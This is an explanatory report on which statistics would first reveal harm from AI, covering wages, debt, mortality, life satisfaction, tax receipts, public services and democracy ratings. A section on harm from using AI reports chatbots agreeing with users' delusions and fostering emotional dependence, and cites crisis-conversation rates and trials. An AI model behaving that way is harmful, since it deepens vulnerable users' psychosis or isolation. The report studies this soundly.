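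A household with no savings might miss a payment within weeks of losing income. Missed payments therefore give early warning of hardship in poor households but late warning in well-off ones. The jobs most exposed to AI include many well-paid ones, so layoffs among software developers would probably take longer to appear in debt figures than layoffs among warehouse staff. Mortgage data also leave out renters, so tracking them requires separate figures on late rent and evictions.

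Poverty and hunger would usually rise later still. A developer whose household income falls from $120,000 to $60,000 doesn't count as poor. The poverty rate also doesn't change when poor people become poorer, because it counts how many people are below a line, not how far below it they are. The official US rate counts cash income before tax, so it leaves out food assistance and tax credits. A supplementary rate includes them and gives a better idea of what families can afford. Hunger is the most direct of these measures, but the government has cancelled its annual food insecurity survey. Applications for food assistance could partly replace it, though they also change when the eligibility rules do.

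Higher housing costs affect newcomers first, because a rise in interest rates increases monthly payments for new buyers but not for owners with fixed-rate mortgages. On a $300,000 loan over 30 years, the monthly payment is about $1,800 at 6% interest and $2,050 at 7.28%, the US mortgage rate on AI, Work and the Economy's October dashboard. Young people who struggle to find a first job are also the most likely to need a first home, so they can face both problems at once, which neither the average wage nor the average housing cost would show.

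### When the gains are concentrated

Total consumption can grow while most households spend less. Suppose the richest tenth of households do 40% of all spending. If they spend 10% more and everyone else spends 4% less, the total rises by 1.6%.

Income from capital makes this more likely, because people own capital much less equally than they earn wages. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for public stock ownership. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that corporate profits rose by about $401 billion, or 9%, in the second quarter of 2026. If shareholders spend part of such gains, shops and restaurants may be busy even though many of their former customers no longer come.

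Wages could become concentrated too. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, pay rises for a shrinking group that machines can't yet replace and collapses for everyone else. The average wage could rise for some time during such a collapse. The median wage would fall sooner, once machines could replace about half of workers, and wages in the first occupations affected would fall even earlier.

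A falling labour share doesn't have to reduce anyone's consumption. If workers owned enough company shares, or the state taxed profits and paid everyone a basic income, households could live better on lower wages. However, wages also supply much of the government's tax revenue and give workers influence, and consumption data would not show the loss of either.

### Which measures would move first

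| Measure | Timing | Publication lag | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Before average pay falls, if productivity is growing | About 5 weeks | Falls for many reasons besides AI |
| Average real pay | As pay falls | About 2 weeks | People who have lost work |
| Total consumption | Up to a year or more after incomes fall | About a month | Losses hidden by spending of the rich |
| Missed debt payments | Weeks to more than a year after incomes fall | 1–3 months | People without debts |
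| Median household income | As incomes fall | 9–20 months | Losses below the middle |
| Poverty | After savings or benefits run out, for many | 9–20 months | People who were well off before |

The labour share would probably move first, but it can't show whether harm will follow or whether AI is responsible. Pay for new hires in occupations exposed to AI looks more useful, because employers can offer newcomers less without cutting current salaries. The fall in earnings among new graduates with the most exposed majors may be an early example of this.

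Pay data for 2026 are weak but mixed. Real hourly compensation was 0.1% lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 0.7% higher in the third. Over the year to November, hourly wages still rose less than prices. Compensation also includes benefits, bonuses and some stock options, which go disproportionately to well-paid employees, so average real compensation can grow while ordinary wages fall slightly behind prices.

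Household finances didn't show widespread distress in the autumn. AI, Work and the Economy's October dashboard put US mortgage arrears at 1.86%, which it classed as normal, although the site argues that AI has been displacing workers for two to four years. The dashboard's labour share indicator had crossed its trigger. House prices had risen 1.9% over the year, less than consumer prices, so homeowners had slightly less real wealth to fall back on if they lost a job.

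Low mortgage arrears are good evidence that homeowners had not run out of money in large numbers by the autumn of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about people who had lost work earlier that year, many of whom would still have been living on savings, or about graduates who had never had a mortgage.

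## Mortality, mental health and life satisfaction

Losing a job can damage a worker's health well before the family's savings run out. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Pennsylvania, where steelmakers and other large employers cut staff heavily in the early 1980s. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched a sample of the state's wage records to national death records up to 2006.

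They followed 21,573 men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm shrank to at least 30% below its peak size. Of the men, 7,256 met this definition. Looking only at mass layoffs helps to separate cause from effect. A man who loses his job because he is ill may die early anyway, but one man's illness doesn't cause a mass layoff.

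Soon after displacement, the men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than it would otherwise have been. After 20 years, it was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men displaced near retirement age were much less affected.

Firms might still have chosen to lay off their least healthy workers. To test this, the two economists compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including men who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. After they adjusted for the share of men who left, their long-run estimates were roughly the same size.

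Lower pay probably explains much of the lasting increase in mortality. Displacement cut the men's long-run earnings by 15% to 20%. In the same data, men who earned 10% less had a death rate about 5% higher, so a loss of this size predicts a rise in mortality of 7.5% to 10%, which is more than half of the long-run increase. This doesn't prove that lower pay caused the deaths, because depression after a layoff could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life. Sullivan and von Wachter suggest that acute stress caused the early jump in deaths.

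The Pennsylvania figures may be too high for a typical layoff. They come from men who lost long-held jobs in a severe regional slump, in a country where losing a job can also mean losing health insurance. European results are mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths for up to four years and a Finnish one that found none. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, which uses Dutch records, finds that losing a job when a firm closed raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. All this evidence covers people who lost a job, so it may not apply to graduates who never found one.

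Even a large effect on displaced workers would barely show up in national death statistics. Suppose AI displaces a million workers whose normal death rate is 4 per 1,000 a year, close to that of the Pennsylvania men around 1990. If that rate rose by 50% to 100%, there would be 2,000 to 4,000 extra deaths in the first year. About 3 million Americans die each year, so the total would rise by roughly 0.1%, far less than the difference between a mild flu winter and a severe one.

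Linking wage records to death records would reveal the effect much sooner. Among 10,000 displaced workers with the same normal death rate, we would expect 40 deaths a year, give or take about 6 by chance. A 50% rise would add 20 deaths, or more than three standard errors. A state that routinely linked these records could probably detect the effect within a year or so of a mass layoff, whereas the Pennsylvania study came out more than 20 years after most of the layoffs.

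### How deaths can fall while people lose jobs

In the US and several other countries, total mortality has often fallen when unemployment rose, even if job loss itself kills people. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared US areas that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with areas it hit less hard. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, an area's age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5%. A rise of 4.6 points, the national increase, would therefore cut the death rate by 2.3%. The reduction lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates are less precise.

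This surprised many specialists. In 2023 the same researchers asked more than 300 experts how the recession had affected US mortality. Half predicted a rise, and only 27% predicted a fall.

About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had a job to lose. They benefited indirectly. Lower economic activity made the air cleaner, which may explain between a fifth and all of the fall in deaths. Finkelstein and colleagues found little evidence for another popular explanation, that people with less work have more time to look after themselves.

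Both findings can hold in the same town. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 residents die in a normal year. A factory closes and displaces 1,000 workers, and yearly deaths among them double from 4 to 8. Cleaner air cuts deaths among everyone else by 2%, from 996 to 976. Total deaths still fall, from 1,000 to 984. The two effects also occur at different times, because much of the harm to displaced workers comes years after the recession has ended.

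Deaths may not fall in every downturn. Finkelstein and colleagues compare areas with each other, so their method misses anything that affected the whole country, such as a general rise in despair. They cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years that found small recessions were associated with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality. Other research they cite finds that fatal overdoses rose in US counties that lost more jobs to Chinese imports.

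An AI transformation could also differ from a recession because output might grow while people lose work. Power stations and lorries would then run as much as before, so the air would not get cleaner, as it can in a recession. But AI might improve medicine. If better diagnosis and treatment cut US deaths by 2%, 60,000 fewer people would die each year, enough to offset a doubled death rate among 15 million newly displaced workers. A stable national death rate would therefore be weak evidence that people who lost their jobs were all right.

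### When the figures arrive

Deaths are among the fastest health statistics, but the details take longer. These are approximate delays for US data.

| Measure | Publication lag | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly deaths, all causes | 1–2 weeks, incomplete at first | Late death certificates |
| Drug overdose deaths | About 4 months | Toxicology tests |
| Suicides | Several months | Coroners' investigations |
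| Final death statistics | About a year after the year ends | Coding and checking causes |
| Complete life tables | About two years after the year ends | Need for final deaths and population figures |

Overdoses and suicides, two of the three causes of death counted as "deaths of despair", are therefore among the last to show up. Death certificates are also little help with attribution. In the United States, they list the person's usual occupation but not whether the person had recently lost a job.

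To spot an unusual rise in deaths quickly, statisticians calculate excess mortality, which is the number of observed deaths minus the number expected. They usually estimate expected deaths from the same weeks in earlier years. If a region expects 1,000 deaths in a week and records 1,150, the excess is 150, or 15%. Chance would typically move the count by about 32, so the excess probably has some other cause. But if only 80% of the death certificates have arrived, the region has counted 920 deaths and seems to have 80 fewer than expected. Agencies can scale up the latest counts to allow for this, which works as long as certificates arrive at their usual speed.

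Excess mortality works well for detecting sudden events such as a heatwave or a pandemic, but poorly for slow rises in deaths in small groups. For example, the rise in midlife deaths among white Americans added only about 48 deaths a week in its first year, when about 46,000 Americans died in an average week. A total of that size varies by about 200 through chance alone.

Separating deaths by group helps, but the baseline can still hide a slow rise. Suppose a group's deaths increase by 3% every year. If analysts calculate expected deaths by extending the recent trend, they will find no excess. If they use the average of the past five years, they will find an excess of about 9% that never grows, however high deaths climb. A baseline fixed before the rise began avoids this problem, which is why Case and Deaton's comparison with 1998 was revealing.

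### Life satisfaction before the Arab uprisings

Surveys can show that people's lives are getting worse even if nobody dies. The polling company Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). It classes them as "thriving" if they rate their current lives 7 or higher and expect to rate them 8 or higher in five years.

*Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* (Clifton and Morales, February 2011) reported that the share of people classed as thriving had fallen by 17 percentage points in Egypt since 2005, to 12%, and by 10 points in Tunisia since 2008. Protesters had just overthrown Tunisia's government, and Egypt's president fell from power later that month. According to National Review, GDP per head grew by 34% in Egypt and 32% in Tunisia over about five years, although figures that high probably include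 some inflation.

The falls are too large for sampling error to explain. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people a year in each country before 2009 and about 2,000 in 2009 and 2010, so the standard error of the Egyptian change is roughly 2 points. The lead time also looks long, since Egypt's largest drop came between 2007 and 2008, about three years before the uprising, according to HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose*.

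Other measures gave little warning. Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Unhappy Development*, note that in the 2000s extreme poverty fell in almost every developing Arab economy, child mortality declined and school enrolment rose. Income inequality was moderate and mostly stable. In 2010 an index of failing states ranked Tunisia 118th out of 177 countries, among the less fragile. Yet Egypt's average score on the life satisfaction ladder fell from 5.5 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2010.

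They link the decline mainly to dissatisfaction with living standards and, to a lesser extent, to worsening job prospects. Governments had long offered free services and public jobs in exchange for political support, but could no longer afford to. Schooling was still free and enrolment looked good, but teachers were often absent. Young people were better educated than their parents but struggled to find good work. Something similar could happen if AI reduced graduate hiring while output and school enrolment kept rising.

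Life satisfaction is a weaker political warning than this story suggests. Clifton and Morales published after the upheaval had begun, when it was easy to see which figures mattered. Some officials had seen the data earlier. A World Bank blog post describes how its author toured the region for three years before the uprisings and briefed ministers on Gallup's surveys. But other indicators were good at the time. Tunisia rose from 40th to 32nd in a national competitiveness ranking in 2010, according to a later Gallup report.

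Answers about life satisfaction also depend on the questions asked just before, an effect the World Happiness Report (2013) describes as relatively large for such surveys. If interviewers asked about corruption just before the ladder question one year and about family the next, the average could change even if people's lives had not. Gallup's series were also short. Egypt's had only about five years of data, which is too few to show how much the figure normally moves.

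A more serious problem is that life satisfaction has fallen in other countries without a revolution following. Arampatzi and colleagues mention several transition countries where wellbeing fell during rapid growth. China in the 1990s is a well-known example, and its government survived.

Studies of many countries help because they include countries where no uprising occurred. Witte, Burger and Ianchovichina (2020), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Peaceful Uprisings*, examined 119 countries from 2007 to 2014 and found that more dissatisfaction led to more peaceful uprisings, but not to more violent ones. This is an average relationship, which is much easier to find than a rule that predicts the country and year of an uprising. Brookings' *Why are people protesting?*, written by members of the same team, acknowledges that earlier models based on grievances or other theories did not reliably predict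 nonviolent uprisings.

For tracking welfare, though, a fall in life satisfaction matters whether or not anyone protests. Egypt's figures would have been worth acting on even if the government had stayed in power, because people reported that their lives had worsened.

The main limitation is again that small changes are hard to detect. Ladder answers typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so comparing two simple random samples of 2,000 people each gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.18 points in the average. Egypt's fall was five times as large. If 2% of adults lost their jobs to AI and their ratings each fell by a full point, the national average would fall by only 0.02. To detect such a loss, surveys would need questions about work and occupation, and enough respondents in exposed jobs.

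Questions about anxiety, depression and loneliness can pick up distress more directly, and they can produce results quickly. During the pandemic, the US Census Bureau asked about symptoms of anxiety and depression every week or two and published the results soon afterwards, although usually fewer than one in ten of the people it contacted replied. Like the ladder, these questions don't show why people feel the way they do.

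### Harm from using AI

AI could also affect people's health without anyone losing a job. Some people may come to depend on a chatbot, see less of their friends or become more deluded as it agrees with them. AI companies can see some of this in chatbot conversations long before it would appear in death records.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society puts the first two groups at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

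These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI acknowledges that many of the cases may be false alarms because the problems are so rare. The rates also have no comparison group. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. A service with hundreds of millions of users would therefore have many suicidal users even if it made nobody worse, and it might help some of them.

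People in distress also seek out chatbots, so chatbot use and poor mental health are correlated. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, as did almost half of those in severe distress. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users are severely distressed, and 48 of them use AI for support, along with 270 of the other 900. Severe distress would then be about twice as common among those who use AI for support (15%) as among those who don't (8%), even if AI had no effect on anyone's mental health.

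Medical records also can't easily show whether chatbot use or psychotic symptoms came first. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes a review of records at a large medical centre that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. In 61% of these cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis. A chatbot that endorses a delusion could plausibly make it worse, but a person who is becoming psychotic may also talk to a chatbot more.

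Following people over time helps only partly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing, but the indirect links from use to wellbeing were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all at once, so loneliness could have driven the use. It also missed nearly two-thirds of the original group.

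The best evidence on cause comes from randomised trials. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and its members saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Mood, general wellbeing and working time didn't change significantly.

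Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. But participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. They had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may not have signed up.

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small for one person but not for a population. If 10% of people count as severely lonely, a rise of that size in everyone's loneliness score would increase the share to about 12%. Two surveys of 2,000 people would probably miss that increase but would have a good chance of detecting the shift in the average score. Agencies that publish only the share above a cut-off therefore lose some early warning.

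Other trials have found little sign of general harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood in the moment, but the benefit faded with repeated use, and after a month there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health. All participants used a chatbot, so the study can't show what happens to people who use none.

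*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. Talking to the companion had no overall effect on loneliness. A trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the result doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues. Product design also matters. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to an app built to support wellbeing became less lonely and had more positive moods than a control group, though their negative moods didn't improve.

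All of these trials are short. *Optimising for Flourishing* points out that losing contact with others could weaken people's social skills over years, even if they don't feel lonely at first. A trial lasting a few weeks would miss that.

Companies could publish the rates of crisis conversations weekly, which would make them some of the fastest health data available. But OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions, methods and users will change. A rise in the suicide figure from 0.15% to 0.20% could mean that more people were in danger, that the detector had improved or that users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Running the new detector on a stored sample of old conversations would show how much of the rise came from the detector.

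## Tax revenue, public services and political institutions

A rise in deaths or a fall in life satisfaction lasts longer if no agency measures it, no office can pay for help, and voters can't remove officials who ignore it. Institutions largely determine whether anyone notices and repairs such losses, so measures of welfare should include how well institutions work. The Soviet Union had death records but no contested elections or free press to make its leaders act on them. AI could weaken institutions by reducing their funding, increasing their workload or shifting the balance of political power.

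### How far governments depend on work

Individual income taxes supplied 52.9% of US federal receipts and social insurance taxes 33.3% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to June 2026), according to the Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026). The total of 86% overstates the dependence on wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. Withheld tax is a closer measure, since employers deduct most of it from pay. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026) estimates that withheld taxes supplied $2,506 billion of the $3,655 billion in federal revenue from October to May, or 69%.

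Europe relies somewhat more on taxing what people buy. The European Commission (2026) reports that in 2024 labour taxes made up 51.5% of all tax revenue in the European Union, consumption taxes 26.8% and capital taxes 21.6%. But people pay much of their consumption tax out of wages, so revenue from it would probably fall too if wages fell.

Most rich countries tax income from work considerably more than income from capital, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. Revenue can therefore fall while the economy grows. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits, which make up the rest of its income, at 10%. If AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 50% while raising GDP by 5%, tax revenue falls by about 4.5%.

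| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 105 |
| Wages | 60 | 52.5 |
| Profits | 40 | 52.5 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 15.75 |
| Tax on profits | 4 | 5.25 |
| Total revenue | 22 | 21 |

Revenue falls by 4.5%, just as more people need benefits. The result depends on how much GDP grows and how far the labour share falls. With GDP growth of 5%, revenue falls only if the labour share drops below 54.8%, but with growth of 2% the threshold is 57.8%.

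ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours faster AI adoption, argues that labour's share of US income is very unlikely to fall far enough to reduce tax revenue. In its model, the share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year before revenue fell. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. ITIF expects most displaced workers to find other jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

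The model cautiously assumes no extra tax from the profits that replace wages. But it measures revenue in current dollars, and its baseline revenue grows by about 4% a year. If half of that growth is inflation, real revenue starts to shrink after a fall in the labour share about half as large as the fall needed to shrink revenue in current dollars. The latest yearly fall in the US nonfarm labour share, about 1.9 points, is close to that size, but the decline would have to continue for several years to do serious damage.

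Taxes on profits have not made up the difference so far. US corporate tax receipts were 30% lower from October to May than a year earlier, although profits were growing strongly by the spring. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) attributes part of an earlier fall to a 2025 law that lets companies deduct more of what they invest. If the law also caused the latest fall, an AI investment boom would temporarily hold down the tax collected on AI profits.

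CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that federal revenue will rise from 17.5% of GDP in 2026 to 17.8% in 2036, with payroll taxes steady at 5.7%. Payroll tax rates rarely change, so a lasting fall below 5.7% would be a fairly clear sign that wages were shrinking as a share of GDP. It could also mean that pay was shifting to top earners, because most of the payroll tax doesn't apply to earnings above a yearly limit.

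In an extreme transformation, taxing wages would not raise enough revenue to fund the government. If workers received 20% of national income, a 50% tax on their pay would raise 10% of GDP, while the US federal government alone collected 17.3% in fiscal 2025. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, conclude that governments would then have to rely mainly on taxing consumption. They also describe a later stage in which AI systems use a growing share of output to expand, which would shrink the consumption tax base too. A fall in household consumption as a share of GDP would be an early sign of that stage, though an ordinary investment boom also lowers that share.

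### Tax payments as a fast signal

Figures on withheld taxes are among the fastest economic data available. Large employers send the money within days of each payday, and the Treasury publishes its deposits every working day. CBO's estimates for May came out on 8 June. The deposit figures have no sampling error because they record actual payments.

Between October 2025 and May 2026, withheld taxes were 4% higher than a year earlier, so they showed no sign of a collapse in pay. A smaller fall in pay might be hard to detect. If AI reduced total wages by 1%, withheld taxes would fall by about $3 billion a month. By comparison, CBO's estimate of all federal revenue for September 2025, based on daily figures, was $9 billion too low. Analysts would need several months of withholding data, adjusted for the number of paydays, before they could trust a change of that size.

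Tax receipts can also rise while jobs are being lost. Suppose a firm doesn't replace ten juniors who earned $50,000 each, and pays the $500,000 it saves to one AI engineer. If it withheld 20% of the juniors' pay and withholds 35% of the engineer's, the tax it withholds rises from $100,000 to $175,000, although ten junior jobs have gone. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* that income tax collections rise with asset values as well as employment. A boom in AI shares could therefore keep revenue high for years while hiring is weak.

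Total revenue is a worse signal than withheld tax because laws and court rulings affect it so much. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports record receipts of $5.40 trillion, up 3%. They would have risen about 6% if the government had not refunded $145 billion of tariffs after a Supreme Court ruling. *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) reports that revenue in October 2026 was $36 billion lower than a year earlier, but the earlier figure may have been unusually high because the tax authority had let some people postpone their 2025 payments until early fiscal 2026.

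For early warning, total withheld tax is a safer measure than its separate parts. The Treasury can't tell how much of each deposit is income tax and how much is payroll tax, so it estimates the split and corrects it later. In 2024 it moved $34 billion, or about 0.1% of GDP, from one to the other.

### Queues, backlogs and errors

People may first notice a weakening state when they wait longer for public services. Suppose a benefits office receives and decides 10,000 claims a month and has 20,000 waiting, so a new claimant waits about two months. If layoffs raise claims to 12,000 a month and the staff stays the same, the backlog grows by 2,000 a month. After ten months it reaches 40,000, and a new claimant waits about four months.

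The rise in claims is visible in the first month. Agencies often publish the average time taken on finished cases, but this changes much later. Someone who applies in month ten and waits four months enters that average only in month fourteen.

| Measure | When it moves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New applications | Before the queue grows | AI makes applying easier |
| Staff per case | Before the queue grows | Software may do some of the work |
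| Backlog | As the service gets worse | Hasty rejections shrink it |
| Time taken on finished cases | After the queue grows | It leaves out everyone still waiting |
| Error rate | When auditors check old cases | Audits differ in strictness |
| Successful appeals | Months or years later | Many people never appeal |

These measures are weak evidence about causes. The backlog of the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, roughly doubled from about 38,000 cases at the end of 2019 to about 77,000 in March 2025. The pandemic and a shortage of lawyers and court time explain the increase well enough without AI.

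AI could shorten such queues. In a British government trial published in 2025, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no solid evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

AI can also lengthen queues by making applications and complaints almost effortless to write. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency worried that AI-written proposals would strain its reviewers. Courts have a similar problem with invented references. In a case before the High Court in London in June 2025, 18 of the 45 rulings a solicitor had cited didn't exist. He had relied on research his client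 had done with the help of AI.

A rise in applications can be a good sign, since AI may help people who struggle with forms to claim what the law entitles them to. The number of approvals helps show whether this is happening. If applications rise from 10,000 to 15,000 and approvals from 7,000 to 10,000, the office is reaching more people who qualify. If approvals stay at 7,000, either the extra applications mostly waste the office's time or the office has become stricter.

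Faster processing can hide serious mistakes. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme later known as Robodebt automatically compared benefit payments with tax records, using simple arithmetic rather than AI. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned too much while unemployed. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A count of cases processed would have made the scheme look like a success.

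Error rates would reveal some of this, but they are published late. The US food assistance programme's payment error rate for fiscal 2024, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.93%, and it was published nine months after the year ended. An agency that introduces an AI system could detect errors sooner if its staff rechecked a random sample of decisions every week.

### Experts' ratings of democracy

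The main measures of political institutions rely on judgement, because qualities such as the independence of courts can't be counted. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based in Sweden, asks several thousand experts to rate things like how freely journalists can criticise the government, and aims for at least five experts per question and country. Experts may use the scale differently, with one choosing "partly free" where another would choose "mostly free", so V-Dem also asks them to rate invented countries. A statistical model uses these ratings, and the pattern of disagreement among experts, to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, and gives less weight to the unreliable ones.

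The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine dozens of existing ratings and surveys into six scores, including the rule of law and government effectiveness, and give more weight to more reliable sources. A simplified version of the method weights each source by one over its squared standard error. Suppose one source rates a country's courts at −0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, where 0 is the world average, and a noisier one rates them at +0.2 with a standard error of 0.4. The weights are 25 and 6.25, or 80% and 20%, so the combined score is −0.28. Its standard error is 1/√31.25, or about 0.18, and the 95% range runs from −0.63 to +0.07, so even the two sources together can't show that these courts are worse than average.

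The calculation also assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If both sets of raters read the same gloomy news coverage, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

Both measures are slow. V-Dem usually publishes in March and covers the previous calendar year, so damage to a country's courts in January 2027 would first appear in March 2028. The World Bank's scores usually come out later in the year. The Bank's long-standing method also sets the world average to zero every year, so a decline that affected all countries equally would not show up.

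Researchers also disagree about whether the recent worldwide decline in democracy ratings is real. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared the ratings with facts that require little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade, and suggested that the experts who rate countries may have become more pessimistic. Researchers connected with V-Dem replied that they had checked their data for such a bias and found little evidence of it, and argued that countable facts don't capture the subtler methods of modern autocrats.

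A leader who controls the television stations can win an honestly counted election, so a steady rate of election defeats is only weak evidence that democracy is healthy. But the criticism of expert ratings is important for early warning, because experts who read every day that AI threatens democracy might lower their ratings before anything had changed. A fall in the ratings is more convincing if it comes with a rise in things that can be counted, such as journalists in prison or court orders that the government ignores.

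### Forecasting state failure

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict the worst institutional failures two years ahead. They worked for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. Their list of 141 episodes from 1955 to 2003 includes civil wars, genocides, collapses of central government and sudden shifts from democracy to authoritarian rule.

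They matched 117 of these episodes with stable countries from the same region and year, three for each episode, and looked for differences two years before the trouble began. Four variables were enough:

- Type of government. The odds of instability in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions were about 37 times those in full autocracies.
- Infant mortality, compared with the world average that year. The odds were nearly seven times as high in a country at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th.
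- Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, which raised the odds 22-fold.
- State discrimination against a minority, which roughly doubled them.

Infant mortality, the figure that alarmed Emmanuel Todd about the Soviet Union, probably reflects how well a state looks after its people overall. It can therefore be a warning sign of collapse without being a cause.

The model correctly classified about 80% of the unstable cases and 82% of the stable ones. In a harder test, Goldstone and colleagues forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only data from before that year, and counted the riskiest fifth of countries as alarms.

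| | Instability two years later | No instability |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of 21 failures, but state failure is so rare that only 18 of its 251 alarms, or 7%, were correct. The probability of failure was therefore 7% after an alarm and 0.3% without one, compared with 1.7% overall. Some of the false alarms were only early, because an alarm counted as false even if the country collapsed a year later than forecast.

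In the paper's forecasting test, 14 of the about 125 cases in the riskiest tenth became unstable, or 11%. The share was 87% in the matched sample, but that sample was built so that a quarter of its cases were failures, and failures are rarer than that in practice. An 11% risk is enough to justify sending more diplomats or stocking food, but not to treat a collapse as likely.

The model has also become less accurate. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the original test, and has been relatively poor since. The Arab uprisings, which began in autocracies the model tends to rate as fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. An AI transformation could make them change much faster.

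Even at its best, the model would give little warning of harm from AI in a rich country, because full democracies with low infant mortality get low risk scores almost whatever happens to their economies. Goldstone and colleagues tested inequality, recession, inflation and public debt, and none was statistically significant once the model's four variables were included. This is some reassurance that economic trouble alone rarely destabilizes a state. However, none of the recessions in their data involved a lasting loss of demand for human work.

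### Who holds power over AI

Democracy ratings cover governments, but AI may also shift power to the companies that build it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a way to track this. They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B if A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. They describe each such relationship mainly by four dimensions:

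- Bases: the resources A has, such as money, data or computing power.
- Means: how A uses them, for example by lobbying or funding research.
- Scope: which of B's actions A can affect.
- Degree: how much A changes the probability of each action.

Suppose an AI company lobbies a government against a safety law. The company's base is money, its means is lobbying, and the scope includes the vote on the law. If lobbying lowers the law's chance of passing from 60% to 40%, the degree is 20 percentage points. The index would also record what the company gives up to apply pressure and what the government loses by giving in.

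Kim and colleagues suggest starting with four groups: universities, civil society, technology companies and governments. Experts from each group would choose the indicators by answering questions anonymously over several rounds. They would see a summary of everyone's answers after each round and continue until their views settled. The index would not treat equal power as ideal, because governments should have more say over laws than companies.

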